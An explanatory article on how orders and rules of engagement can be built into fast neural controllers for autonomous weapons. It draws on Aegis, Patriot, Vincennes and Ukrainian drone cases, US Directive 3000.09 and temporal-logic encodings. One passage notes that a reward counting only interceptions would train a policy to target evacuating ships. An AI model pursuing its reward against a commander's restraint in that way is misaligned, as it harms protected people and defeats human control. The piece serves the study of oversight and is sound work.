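# Getting standing orders and commander's intent into fast reactive control policies

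## What are standing orders and commander's intent, and why do fast controllers make them hard to apply?

Standing orders are instructions that stay in force until someone withdraws them and apply whenever their condition holds. Ships and armies use them because the person in charge cannot be present for every decision. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. Subordinates rely on it when the plan no longer fits. Both were developed for people, who can read an instruction, look at the situation in front of them and judge whether the instruction applies.

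A learned controller, usually a neural network, may steer a boat or a drone by choosing a new action tens or hundreds of times a second, which is too fast for a person or a large language model to reason about each choice. Getting such a controller to follow an instruction in ordinary words is an engineering problem, but much of it is familiar from military life, where commanders have long had to restrain people acting out of their sight.

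### Standing orders, rules of engagement and intent

At sea, "standing orders" has a narrow, practical meaning. The *Commanding Officers Night Order Book*, part of a US Navy training manual, distinguishes standing orders, which are the captain's policies and directions "under all circumstances", from night orders, which cover how the captain wants the ship run while away from the bridge. The University of Washington's *Master's Standing Orders*, for the officers of a research ship, is a complete civilian set. Some of its orders set numerical limits, such as never entering an ice field with more than three-tenths coverage. Others require the officer of the watch to notify the Master immediately of certain events, such as an engine breakdown or an unexpected change in depth. The officer must also call the Master in any other situation that leaves the officer in doubt. Ocean Navigator (2001)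 gives yacht crews the same general rule, that they should call the captain with any doubt, before an emergency develops.

Because of that catch-all entry, the Master did not have to foresee everything. When the list doesn't cover a situation, the officer's own uncertainty triggers a call to someone with more authority. The officer can still act in the meantime. For example, if a harbour pilot's intentions remain unclear after the officer has asked, the officer notifies the Master and takes whatever action is necessary.

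The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines rules of engagement (ROE) as directives from competent military authority on the circumstances and limitations under which US forces will start or continue combat with forces they encounter. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), ROE specify when, where, how and against whom forces may use force, always within the laws of war. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference for US military lawyers, calls them "the commanders' tools for regulating the use of force".

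A soldier may see the rules of engagement (ROE) only as a pocket card. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* describes the card's contents as brief permissions and prohibitions, worded as "shall", "shall not" and "may", which nobody at that level justifies or explains. The card is based on a much longer document that lawyers, planners and other specialists draft and the commander approves. That document has to stay within the ROE of the commander above, and so on up to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), the baseline for US operations abroad. As many as nine levels of command may add detail on the way down.

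According to Just Security, national policy, conditions in the theatre and international law shape the content of ROE. International law sets a fixed minimum of restraint, but policy and conditions change. They are changing now in the United States, where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has repeatedly attacked "stupid rules of engagement", most recently at a news conference in March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch. A controller under ROE therefore needs orders that someone can tighten, loosen or withdraw without rebuilding the controller.

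The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), by contrast, uses the standard joint definition of commander's intent as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which helps subordinates achieve the commander's results "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. The Army pairs intent with "disciplined initiative", which means that subordinates follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation, then act towards the intent and report when they can. The manual gives the example of the Allied landing in Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots blew American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions and communications they found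 nearby, without waiting to regroup.

Delay was part of the reason for this style of command from early on. In its 1905 *Field Service Regulation*, the Army told officers to avoid detailed instructions, stress the goal and leave the means open when an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change in the meantime.

A rule forbids or permits an action, while intent guides action where no rule fits. The two traditions also treat doubt in nearly opposite ways. A ship's officer who is in doubt calls the Master. The US Army wants subordinates to contact their commander if time permits, but they *must* depart from their orders when they cannot reach the commander or have only a short time to seize an opportunity. If they are unsure whether to call or act, they should act, provided they can do so within the intent. A controller that picks an action every few milliseconds is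 always short of time, so copying that passage literally would give it permanent permission to depart from its orders. However, the same manual makes commanders at every level responsible for keeping their soldiers within the law of war and the ROE. The permission is therefore best read as covering how to reach the end state, with the prohibitions still in place, and a machine that acts on intent needs the same limit.

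### The running example

Suppose a neural network trained to intercept hostile craft is steering an uncrewed patrol vessel in a strait during a naval conflict. The commander issues the order "do not engage evacuating vessels", where "engage" means attack. The Department of Defense calls this a restraint, a requirement from a higher command that prohibits an action. It is also a standing order because it has no end date. An hour later, the vessel is closing on a hostile ship about 600 metres away. There is smoke over the ship's stern, and people are climbing down into small boats.

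In this situation, a human crew would investigate before firing. When the lookout reports boats in the water, the officer slows down to allow time to think and studies the ship through binoculars. The officer is unsure whether the people are abandoning ship or are a boarding party, and whether the ship counts as "evacuating" if some leave while others stay at the guns. So the officer holds fire, hails the ship by radio and calls the captain. This is routine and might take half a minute.

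Suppose an empty launch comes out from the shore and heads for the burning ship to take people off. Read literally, the order does not cover the launch, because nobody is evacuating from it and it is travelling towards the fight. But an officer who knew the order's purpose, say to close the strait to hostile ships while letting beaten crews get ashore alive, would leave the launch alone.

A commander has to spell out more of that purpose to some listeners than to others. According to Marine Corps University's *The Cmdr's Intent*, the length and detail of an intent statement depend on how long the commander has worked with the subordinate commanders and staff, and on how much operational experience they have between them. A single sentence may be enough for an officer who has served under the same captain for years, but the patrol vessel's network has only its training to draw on.

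### Policies, control rate and latency

In robotics and machine learning, a *policy* is the function that maps what a system senses to its next action. At time step $t$, the policy $\pi$ takes the observation $o_t$ and returns the action $a_t = \pi(o_t)$. On a boat, the observation might include radar returns, camera images and the boat's speed, and the policy would return an action such as a rudder angle and a throttle setting.

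The *control rate* is how many times a second a controller acts. A 200 Hz controller acts 200 times a second, or once every 5 milliseconds. *Latency* is the delay between an event, or an order, and the action that reflects it. A high control rate does not guarantee low latency. If camera images reach a 200 Hz controller 100 milliseconds late, each action is based on a scene that is 20 steps old.

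At forty knots, or about 20.6 metres a second, the patrol vessel moves about 10 centimetres between one action and the next. If a larger model needs two seconds to look at an image and judge whether the ship ahead is evacuating, the vessel travels about 41 metres and its controller issues 400 actions before the answer arrives. During the crew's half-minute of looking and asking, the vessel would travel about 617 metres at that speed, which is more than the 600 metres between it and the hostile ship.

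People therefore have to make many of their decisions beforehand. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) makes this point about weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. Partly because the surroundings trigger the weapon, its users can decide to use force further in advance than with traditional weapons, based on assumptions about what the circumstances will be. They may not know the exact target, place or time. Armed forces already have automatic weapons of this kind and ways of limiting them, but an evacuation is hard to account for because it can begin after the assumptions are fixed.

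### Why an order has no effect unless someone builds a place for it

*Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, proposes rules of engagement (ROE) as a concrete yet flexible way to regulate military AI and human control over it. The proposal is hard to apply to a fast controller because the controller's policy, $\pi$, is a fixed function once training ends. Developers typically train a policy either to imitate recorded examples or to maximise a *reward*, a number that scores how well each action served the objective. After training, the same observation produces the same action (or, if the policy is partly random, the same odds of each action).

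Suppose the commander sends the order at 14:00. If the order is not part of $o_t$ and played no part in the reward or the training examples, the policy is the same function at 14:01 as it was at 13:59, and it steers the same way given the same scene. The order has no effect because it never reached anything that affects the rudder, not because something overrode it.

A reward that counts only successful interceptions would, if anything, train such a policy to target evacuating ships over those still fighting. A ship that has stopped, with its crew leaving the guns, is an easier target than one that is manoeuvring and shooting back.

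### Four places where an order can enter

Developers can put the order into *training*. They might penalise the policy each time it engages a ship that the simulator has marked as evacuating. This adds no delay at run time, but changing the order means retraining the policy. The method therefore suits a fixed prohibition, such as one from the law of war, far better than a rule that a commander may rewrite next week.

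They can instead make the order part of the *policy's input*, so that $a_t = \pi(o_t, g)$, where $g$ encodes the order. This is usually called conditioning. The operator changes the order by changing $g$, and the new value can take effect at the next step, 5 milliseconds later. Conditioning works only if the policy learned during training to behave differently for different values of $g$. An order unlike any in the training data may have no effect or an odd one.

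An order can also go to a *slower model above the policy*. This slow reasoner, usually a model that handles both images and text, reads the order, looks at the scene perhaps once or twice a second, and passes down a simpler instruction, such as a different target, an area to stay out of, or a command to hold. Robot builders already stack fast and slow models this way. The slow reasoner can take an order in fresh wording without retraining, but the fast controller then acts on a judgement that is already out of date. The 41 metres given above result from a two-second lag.

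The fourth place is *after the policy*, in a shield, a separate component that checks each proposed action and blocks or alters those that would break a rule. A shield does not depend on how the policy was trained, but it must determine separately whether the ship ahead is evacuating. It also needs a safe action to substitute, such as turning away, which is harder in a crowded strait than on open water.

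Designers can combine these. A slow reasoner might determine twice a second whether the ship is evacuating, while a shield uses the latest result to check every action.

### Three ways an order can fail

An order may not be *represented*, meaning that nothing in the system stands for it. For example, an operator may have typed it into a mission plan that the controller never reads. Crews guard against the human version of this lapse. The University of Washington's orders require a relieving officer to go through the standing orders, the night orders and any other special instructions before taking over the watch.

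A system may hold an order and still fail to recognise that it applies. Smoke may hide the boats, the image may be two seconds old, or the detector may have learned from bright orange lifeboats when these are grey inflatables. The military notion of positive identification, which the Department of Defense defines as identification from the observation and analysis of a target's characteristics, covers only part of this problem. It establishes what a vessel is, but not whether its crew is evacuating, and an evacuation may have begun since a correct identification was made a minute ago. The system can also wrongly conclude that a ship is being evacuated, which hinders the mission somewhat but does not violate the restraint.

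The order may also not be *obeyed*. The policy may attack even though the system has the order and has correctly marked the ship as evacuating, perhaps because the reward for interception outweighed the penalty in training, or because the policy learned to give that input little weight. Better cameras won't fix this failure, and a stricter penalty won't help if the detector cannot see through smoke.

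All three look the same from outside, because in each the patrol vessel attacks a ship whose crew is leaving it. An investigator could not tell which had happened from the vessel's track and the damage alone, and would need a log of the orders loaded at the time, what the detector reported and what the policy did next.

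## How do armed forces set limits on weapons that fire faster than people can decide?

Navies met this problem decades ago with anti-ship missiles. A radar antenna 20 metres up can't detect a missile flying five metres above the sea until it is roughly $4.12(\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{5})$ kilometres away, or about 28, because the curve of the Earth hides it. At 300 metres a second, the missile then arrives in about a minute and a half, and at 900 metres a second in about half a minute. In that time the ship has to detect the missile, identify it, aim and fire, preferably with time left for a second attempt.

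Navies responded by deciding in advance what the weapon may shoot at, where, and in what circumstances. The weapon then acts within those limits while a person watches and can stop it. Armies later adopted the same arrangement for weapons that shoot down rockets and mortar bombs. It is the closest thing to an established way of giving standing orders to a fast controller.

### Advance limits and the veto

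Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence. It fires up to 75 rounds a second. According to the US Navy's public description, it searches for targets, evaluates them, tracks them and engages them by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them. The crew can run it manually or leave it in automatic. In automatic, it evaluates an object by how fast it is moving and whether it is heading for the ship.

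Aegis, the combat system that links the radars and missiles of US cruisers and destroyers, gives a crew much more to set. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write US policy on autonomous weapons, describes how the ship's officers prepare "doctrine statements", rules that link the characteristics of a radar track to a response. Depending on the rule, Aegis either proposes an engagement, which a person then has to order, or engages automatically unless a person intervenes. A fire inhibit switch stops the weapons from firing at all.

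A much simplified statement, with invented numbers, might be

$$\text{engage} \iff (r < 20) \land (v > 300) \land (|\theta| < 10^\circ) \land \lnot F$$

where $r$ is the object's distance in kilometres, $v$ is its speed in metres a second, and $\theta$ is the angle between its course and a line to the ship. $F$ is true if the object has answered a radio challenge with a friendly code, a procedure known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar and a radio receiver can supply every term in a fraction of a second, so the rule costs almost no time.

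The officers have to use their judgement when they set the numbers in the rule, before they know whether the ship will meet a missile or an airliner. If they lower the minimum speed to 200, the rule will cover slower cruise missiles, but also a jet airliner that is flying towards the ship and fails to answer the challenge. If they raise it, some real missiles will get through.

On land, the US Army mounted the Phalanx gun on trailers to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortars. Its shells self-destruct in the air so they don't fall on people nearby. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each incoming rocket will land and doesn't intercept those headed for open ground, so its operators can express much of what they want as a map of the places worth defending.

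This method suits rockets and mortar bombs unusually well. They have no crew who might surrender, and the defender can get everything it needs to know from their trajectory. The order "do not engage evacuating vessels" is harder to express in terms of movement, because a ship can keep the same position, speed and heading while its crew stops fighting and starts to leave.

The person with the veto is supposed to catch what the settings miss, but can do so only by seeing something the machine does not account for and having time to act on it. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar, to defend against an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri. The sailors on the Jarrett could have switched the gun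 off, but a burst lasts only a second or two, so they would have had to see the danger before it fired.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so the requirement does not mean that a person must approve each shot, though it is often read that way.

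The clause in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 that comes closest to standing orders is about limits. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a system will complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the system can't do so, it must break off or get more input from the operator before continuing, much as a ship's officer calls the Master when in doubt. However, the system must first detect that it is outside the constraints. A clock and a satellite receiver are enough for limits of time and area. An order about evacuation would fall under "other constraints", and the system would need a way to recognise an evacuation.

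The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must use it in accordance with the law of war and the applicable ROE. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that the system's capabilities, its controls and the operators' training allow them to do this. The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" also includes collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the ROE or the commander's intent. So a patrol vessel's attack on the right ship could still be an unintended engagement because of the harm it did to people in the water.

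Some autonomous weapons must pass a senior review before formal development and again before fielding, with approval from three top officials each time. Weapons like Phalanx and Aegis can be exempt. The exemption covers systems that a person supervises and that defend crewed platforms or occupied installations against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select equipment, not people, as targets. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The supervisor must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

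The uncrewed patrol vessel's classification depends largely on who chooses the target. If an operator picks one hostile ship or a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, and the vessel only steers and times its attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the operator tells it to attack any hostile craft in the strait, the vessel is selecting its own targets from a general class and counts as autonomous.

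Changing an order may also require a new review. The directive calls for one when a system's algorithms, missions or intended targets differ enough from the approved version to fall outside the approval. Retraining a policy to obey a new restraint could trigger this review, but changing a setting that the reviewers had already considered probably would not. This is a procedural reason to give the order its own input instead of training it into the network's weights.

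### The 2026 revision and the quarrel over definitions

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the policy had no fixed revision cycle before. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, asking what would offset them if the revision shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over force (Gallego, 2026).

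The deadline was 3 September. As of early December, there is no reliable public report of a new version, and the January 2023 text is the latest known public version.

The directive mainly distinguishes weapons by who selects the target, and it's not clear that this still separates the cases that matter. A person may "select" a ship by pressing a key beside the top entry on a list that software compiled, ranked and illustrated. The directive's definitions make the weapon semi-autonomous even if the person had three seconds to decide and no independent information. CSIS proposes treating the kill chain, the whole sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right and adding a definition for it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) takes the opposing view, though it says the definitions need an update.

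CSIS describes the problem better, since much of the judgement about a target may now happen in software well before a weapon is launched. But a definition that covers the whole kill chain would also cover many ordinary databases and displays, and a review that broad tends to be less thorough. For a fast controller, it may be more useful to ask the narrower question of what can still change about the target after the last human decision, and whether the machine can detect it.

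Other governments use different wording. According to The Cove, a website of the Australian Army, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A defence bill in the US Congress would put some of the directive's testing and reporting rules into law. It also refers to human judgement but, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out, doesn't describe what that judgement would look like.

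### Treaty talks, the Red Cross and rules of engagement

International talks have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that covers particular kinds of weapon in separate protocols. Its review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed such negotiations beforehand, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

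The conference's final night was largely a dispute over one verb. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, but Reuters also describes hours of argument over a few words. The parties now have until 2028 to work out an instrument that may or may not be binding. The conference's Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement.

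In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also called for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, such as allowing them only where no civilians are present. It also recommended that a person supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time.

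Most of that second list would be familiar to an Aegis officer. The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to meet, at least for the controllers discussed here. A user can predict what a rule with four terms will do when a fast object approaches. With a trained neural network, the user may have only test results, which are weak evidence of what it will do in a scene unlike any in the tests. Whether such a policy is "sufficiently" predictable depends on how much its surroundings can vary and on what else constrains it. An ICRC-style rule restricting use to places without civilians would help in open ocean, but would probably keep the patrol vessel out of a busy strait altogether.

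CISAC's proposal to regulate military AI through rules of engagement (ROE) is attractive in practice because no treaty is expected before 2028, and armed forces already write ROE, train people to follow them and punish some of those who don't. A commander can adapt ROE to one operation in a day, whereas a treaty would need the consent of 127 other governments.

Commanders can tighten rules of engagement (ROE) in a day, but they can loosen them just as quickly. States set their own ROE and keep many of them secret, so an adversary or a court may be unable to find out what restraints a machine was under. ROE are also written for people, so somebody still has to build the detector, choose its threshold and decide what the vessel does when the detector's output is uncertain. ROE are useful as a framework for settling who must make those choices and who signs for them.

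### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, killing three airmen. Official investigations followed in both countries.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the board of inquiry summary that the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They challenged it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no answer and fired in self-defence.

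The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile. The criteria covered the many types of these missiles in use around the world, and a jet descending to land fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. It also found that the crew had complied with their ROE, but that the ROE were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft once the system had classified it as a missile. A power fault in the Tornado's IFF equipment probably kept it from answering the challenge. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

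A restraint on shooting at friendly aircraft was in place, but neither the machine nor the crew recognized the Tornado as friendly. The same few settings could have been used to give the machine a better order. Narrower limits on speed and angle of descent might have excluded the Tornado, but nobody had narrowed them for this war.

The crew also had a veto and about a minute to use it, which is a long time for a fast controller. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on generic threats, with little on spotting false alarms. According to the board, if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their only independent evidence was the lack of a reply to the IFF challenge, which was consistent with the system's classification.

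In the second case, on 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US investigators found that the operators had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. In Scharre's reconstruction, the unit was keeping its launchers on standby to avoid another mistake. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" so that they could fire if necessary. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

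If that account is right, the officer meant "prepare, but wait", but the machine received only the order to prepare. Standby had been the only restraint on the launchers, and the order to make them ready removed it. A separate "hold fire" setting that stayed on until someone specifically cancelled it would have kept readying the launchers separate from permitting them to fire.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report summary. It noted that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in airspace watched by some 60 Patriot units, so the system may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that scale, even a very small error rate kills people. An error rate of one in a million would produce two mistakes on average in two million observations. The board judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy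 missile attack but was poorly suited to the actual conditions, in which Iraqi missiles were few and friendly aircraft were numerous. It recommended more operator involvement and control.

### Vincennes, where people had time to think

More human involvement doesn't always help. On 3 July 1988 the US Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, on the personal order of its captain, Will Rogers, the Vincennes fired two missiles that destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

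Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared the crew's recollections with the data that Aegis had recorded. The data correctly showed that the airliner was inside its assigned air corridor, was sending a civilian identification code, and climbed continuously from take-off until the missiles hit it. People in the control room believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. One operator had reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Others called out falling altitudes while their own displays showed rising ones. Fogarty thought that stress might have played a major part, along with the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit an attack they already expected.

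Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds to decide whether to fire after he learned of a possible threat. The ship sent repeated radio warnings and received no reply. His rules of engagement let him fire on an aircraft that showed hostile intent. US commanders had been freer to do so since the previous year, when Iraqi missiles hit the frigate Stark and killed 37 of its crew.

The order could therefore draw the right distinction, between hostile aircraft and others, and the person applying it had several times as long to decide as the Patriot crew. The failure was again one of recognition, but this time the people involved had accurate data in front of them. A limit set in advance might have worked better. A rule such as "no engagement of a climbing aircraft that is inside a civil corridor and sending a civilian code" needs only quantities that Aegis was already measuring. However,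 an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it by climbing along the corridor while sending a false code, and a captain who had just read about the Stark might well have refused to adopt it.

The comparison is awkward for both sides of the argument about autonomy. In the Tornado case, people accepted a machine's mistaken label, whereas the Vincennes crew made the mistake themselves even though a machine had the altitude right. Adding or removing a human changes which errors get through. In both cases, a check against a second, independent piece of evidence would have helped more than either change. The patrol vessel's supervisor adds very little if they see only the detector's verdict of "not evacuating", so they also need the picture and enough time to look at it.

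### Zaporizhzhia and Bakhmut

The weapons described so far all had a person watching them. That has started to change in Ukraine, partly because jamming cuts the radio link between drones and their pilots.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three people. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had chosen its final target by itself. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), the account rests on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and others of its type. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six transmitted no radio signals. Inside, investigators found a small Nvidia computer of a kind that costs a few hundred dollars. Its unencrypted contents included pictures of the terrain and code that,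 the experts said, showed what kinds of target the system had learned to attack.

Times reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two such drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed the identity of the hardware in the photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). There is therefore good evidence that the computers were present, but the explanation of how the drone that killed the three people behaved comes from one party to the war.

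According to that explanation, the operators sent the drone to a particular gas station. It had been trained to recognise propane tanks and was to find a target there itself during the last part of the flight. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by, without reaching the tanks.

The order in this case could specify a place and a class of object. As far as anyone has reported, it contained nothing about people, and the operators had chosen a place where civilians buy fuel. There is no sign that anyone gave the drone a restraint that it could have disobeyed or failed to recognise as applying. The people who picked the destination were the first responsible for that omission. Limits on targets also do not address the collision. A weapon with the right coordinates and the right class of target may still fly too poorly to reach its target,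 and then it explodes wherever it is. This drone had no antenna, so nobody could call it back.

The case also shows how ambiguous the American definitions are, because the same drone, on the same flight with the same three deaths, could be classified in two ways. If the tanks at one chosen gas station are a discrete group that an operator selected, the drone might count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and avoid senior review. It is autonomous if "propane tanks" is a general class from which the drone made its own selection.

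Ukraine is doing similar work to Russia's. According to Meduza, Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, with no deaths reported so far.

Press reports from the fighting near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, describe a still looser arrangement, in which the only advance limit on autonomous drones was the area where they could attack. An area is the easiest limit to program and check, and along a front line that civilians have left, commanders may assume that whatever moves inside it is an enemy. The arrangement depends on that assumption holding for as long as the drones are flying. Even if it does, the limit protects wounded or surrendering soldiers inside the area no more than those who are shooting.

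An area limit would have the same defect at sea. If the commander of the patrol vessel permitted attacks on all hostile ships inside a box on the chart, the order would still permit an attack on the burning ship after its crew took to the lifeboats, although the law protects people who abandon ship.

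## How can an order be written so that a machine can check it?

The law of war protects the crew of a burning warship more clearly than it protects the ship. Article 12 of the 1949 *Geneva Convention II* requires that wounded, sick or shipwrecked members of the armed forces at sea "shall be respected and protected in all circumstances". According to the ICRC's commentary, a combatant put out of action by shipwreck is inviolable "from that moment". Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, quotes the matching rule on surrender, Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, which forbids attacking anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as out of the fight, as long as that person commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape.

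The most detailed rules about vessels are in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994). Legal and naval experts wrote it in a personal capacity to restate the law, so it isn't a treaty. Its list of enemy vessels exempt from attack, in the text the ICRC publishes, includes vessels that have surrendered, life rafts and lifeboats. A warship whose crew is still leaving it is not on the list and may remain a lawful target if destroying it offers a definite military advantage, although the attacker has to weigh the likely harm to the people in the water beside it.

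The order "do not engage evacuating vessels" therefore gives the ship more protection than the law does. The commander can cancel that extra protection, but not the protection for the people in the water and their boats, so a programmer has to write two separate rules. The empty launch coming out from the shore might need a third. The manual exempts small craft used for coastal rescue, on conditions such as submitting to identification, so the launch's status depends partly on who is running it.

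### The order as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of moments. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a way to reason about programs. In LTL, the order is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{evac}(v) \rightarrow \lnot\,\text{engage}(v)\big)$$

Here $v$ is a particular vessel. The predicate $\text{evac}(v)$ is true while $v$ is evacuating, and $\text{engage}(v)$ is true when the patrol vessel attacks $v$. The arrow means "if ... then", and $\lnot$ means "not". $\mathbf{G}$, for "globally", means that the part in brackets holds now and at every later moment. LTL itself has no variables such as $v$, so the software would keep one copy of the formula for each vessel it tracks.

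For a 200 Hz controller, a moment is one step of 5 milliseconds. At each step, a computer can check the formula almost instantly using two true-or-false values per vessel. The part in brackets is false in only one of the four cases, when $v$ is evacuating and the patrol vessel attacks it. If $v$ is not evacuating, the formula neither forbids nor authorises an attack, so permission to fire has to come from another rule.

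Any breach of this formula happens at a definite step, so a checker that receives each action before the weapon does can block the one that would cause it. But a machine can never detect that the vessel has broken an order such as "eventually report every evacuation to the captain", because the report might still come. Adding a deadline, such as 30 seconds, makes the order checkable.

The programmer also has to decide how long an engagement lasts. A gun burst lasts a second or two, but according to Sparrow, a US Mark 48 torpedo fired at maximum range may run for up to forty minutes. The target's crew could begin to abandon ship in that time. If $\text{engage}(v)$ is true only at the moment of launch, the patrol vessel has obeyed the order even if the torpedo hits a ship that is being evacuated. Sparrow regards such a case as a tragedy and not a war crime, if the target was legitimate at launch.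 But a commander who wants the order to cover weapons already launched has to say so, and needs weapons that accept a command to turn away.

### What the sentence leaves out

An evacuation has no agreed starting point. It might begin when the captain gives the order, when the first boat touches the water, or when most of the crew have left their posts. Only the last two are visible from another vessel. The end is equally unclear, since the crew may put out the fire and climb back aboard.

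The formula above makes this worse because it has no memory. If smoke hides the boats for a single step and $\text{evac}(v)$ becomes false, the prohibition lapses for that step, and one step is long enough to fire. Suppose the detector ran at 200 Hz and wrongly dropped the evacuation once in 10,000 steps. The prohibition would lapse every 50 seconds on average. A version that holds once triggered is

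$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{start}(v) \rightarrow (\lnot\,\text{engage}(v)\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{clear}(v))\big)$$

where $\text{start}(v)$ means that signs of an evacuation have appeared, and $\text{clear}(v)$ means that an officer has looked and decided that it is over. $\mathbf{W}$, or "weak until", requires the left side to hold until the right side becomes true, and to go on holding for good if it never does. The ordinary "until" operator would also require the officer to clear the ship eventually, which nobody can promise if the radio link may fail. The price is that one false alarm protects a fighting ship until somebody reviews it. And an officer can clear a ship this way, but not its crew. Under Article 8 of Additional Protocol I, shipwrecked people keep that status during their rescue, provided they refrain from hostile acts.

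A ship may also evacuate and fight at once, with half the crew in the boats and a gun still firing from the bow. The commander could add an exception:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\text{evac}(v) \land \lnot\,\text{firing}(v)) \rightarrow \lnot\,\text{engage}(v)\big)$$

The sign $\land$ means "and", so the ship loses the order's protection while it is firing. Its lifeboats should keep that protection, because the people in them aren't the ones shooting, so they need a separate formula without this exception. A lifeboat from which somebody opens fire is a harder case. Under the San Remo Manual, a lifeboat that breaks the conditions of its exemption may be attacked only if capture and every other means of control have failed, the breach is grave enough to make it a military objective, and the harm would be proportionate. Checking all that would take a good deal of software, and it is probably wiser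 to send the case to a person. Even deciding whether $\text{firing}(v)$ is true can be difficult, because ammunition exploding in a fire can resemble gunfire.

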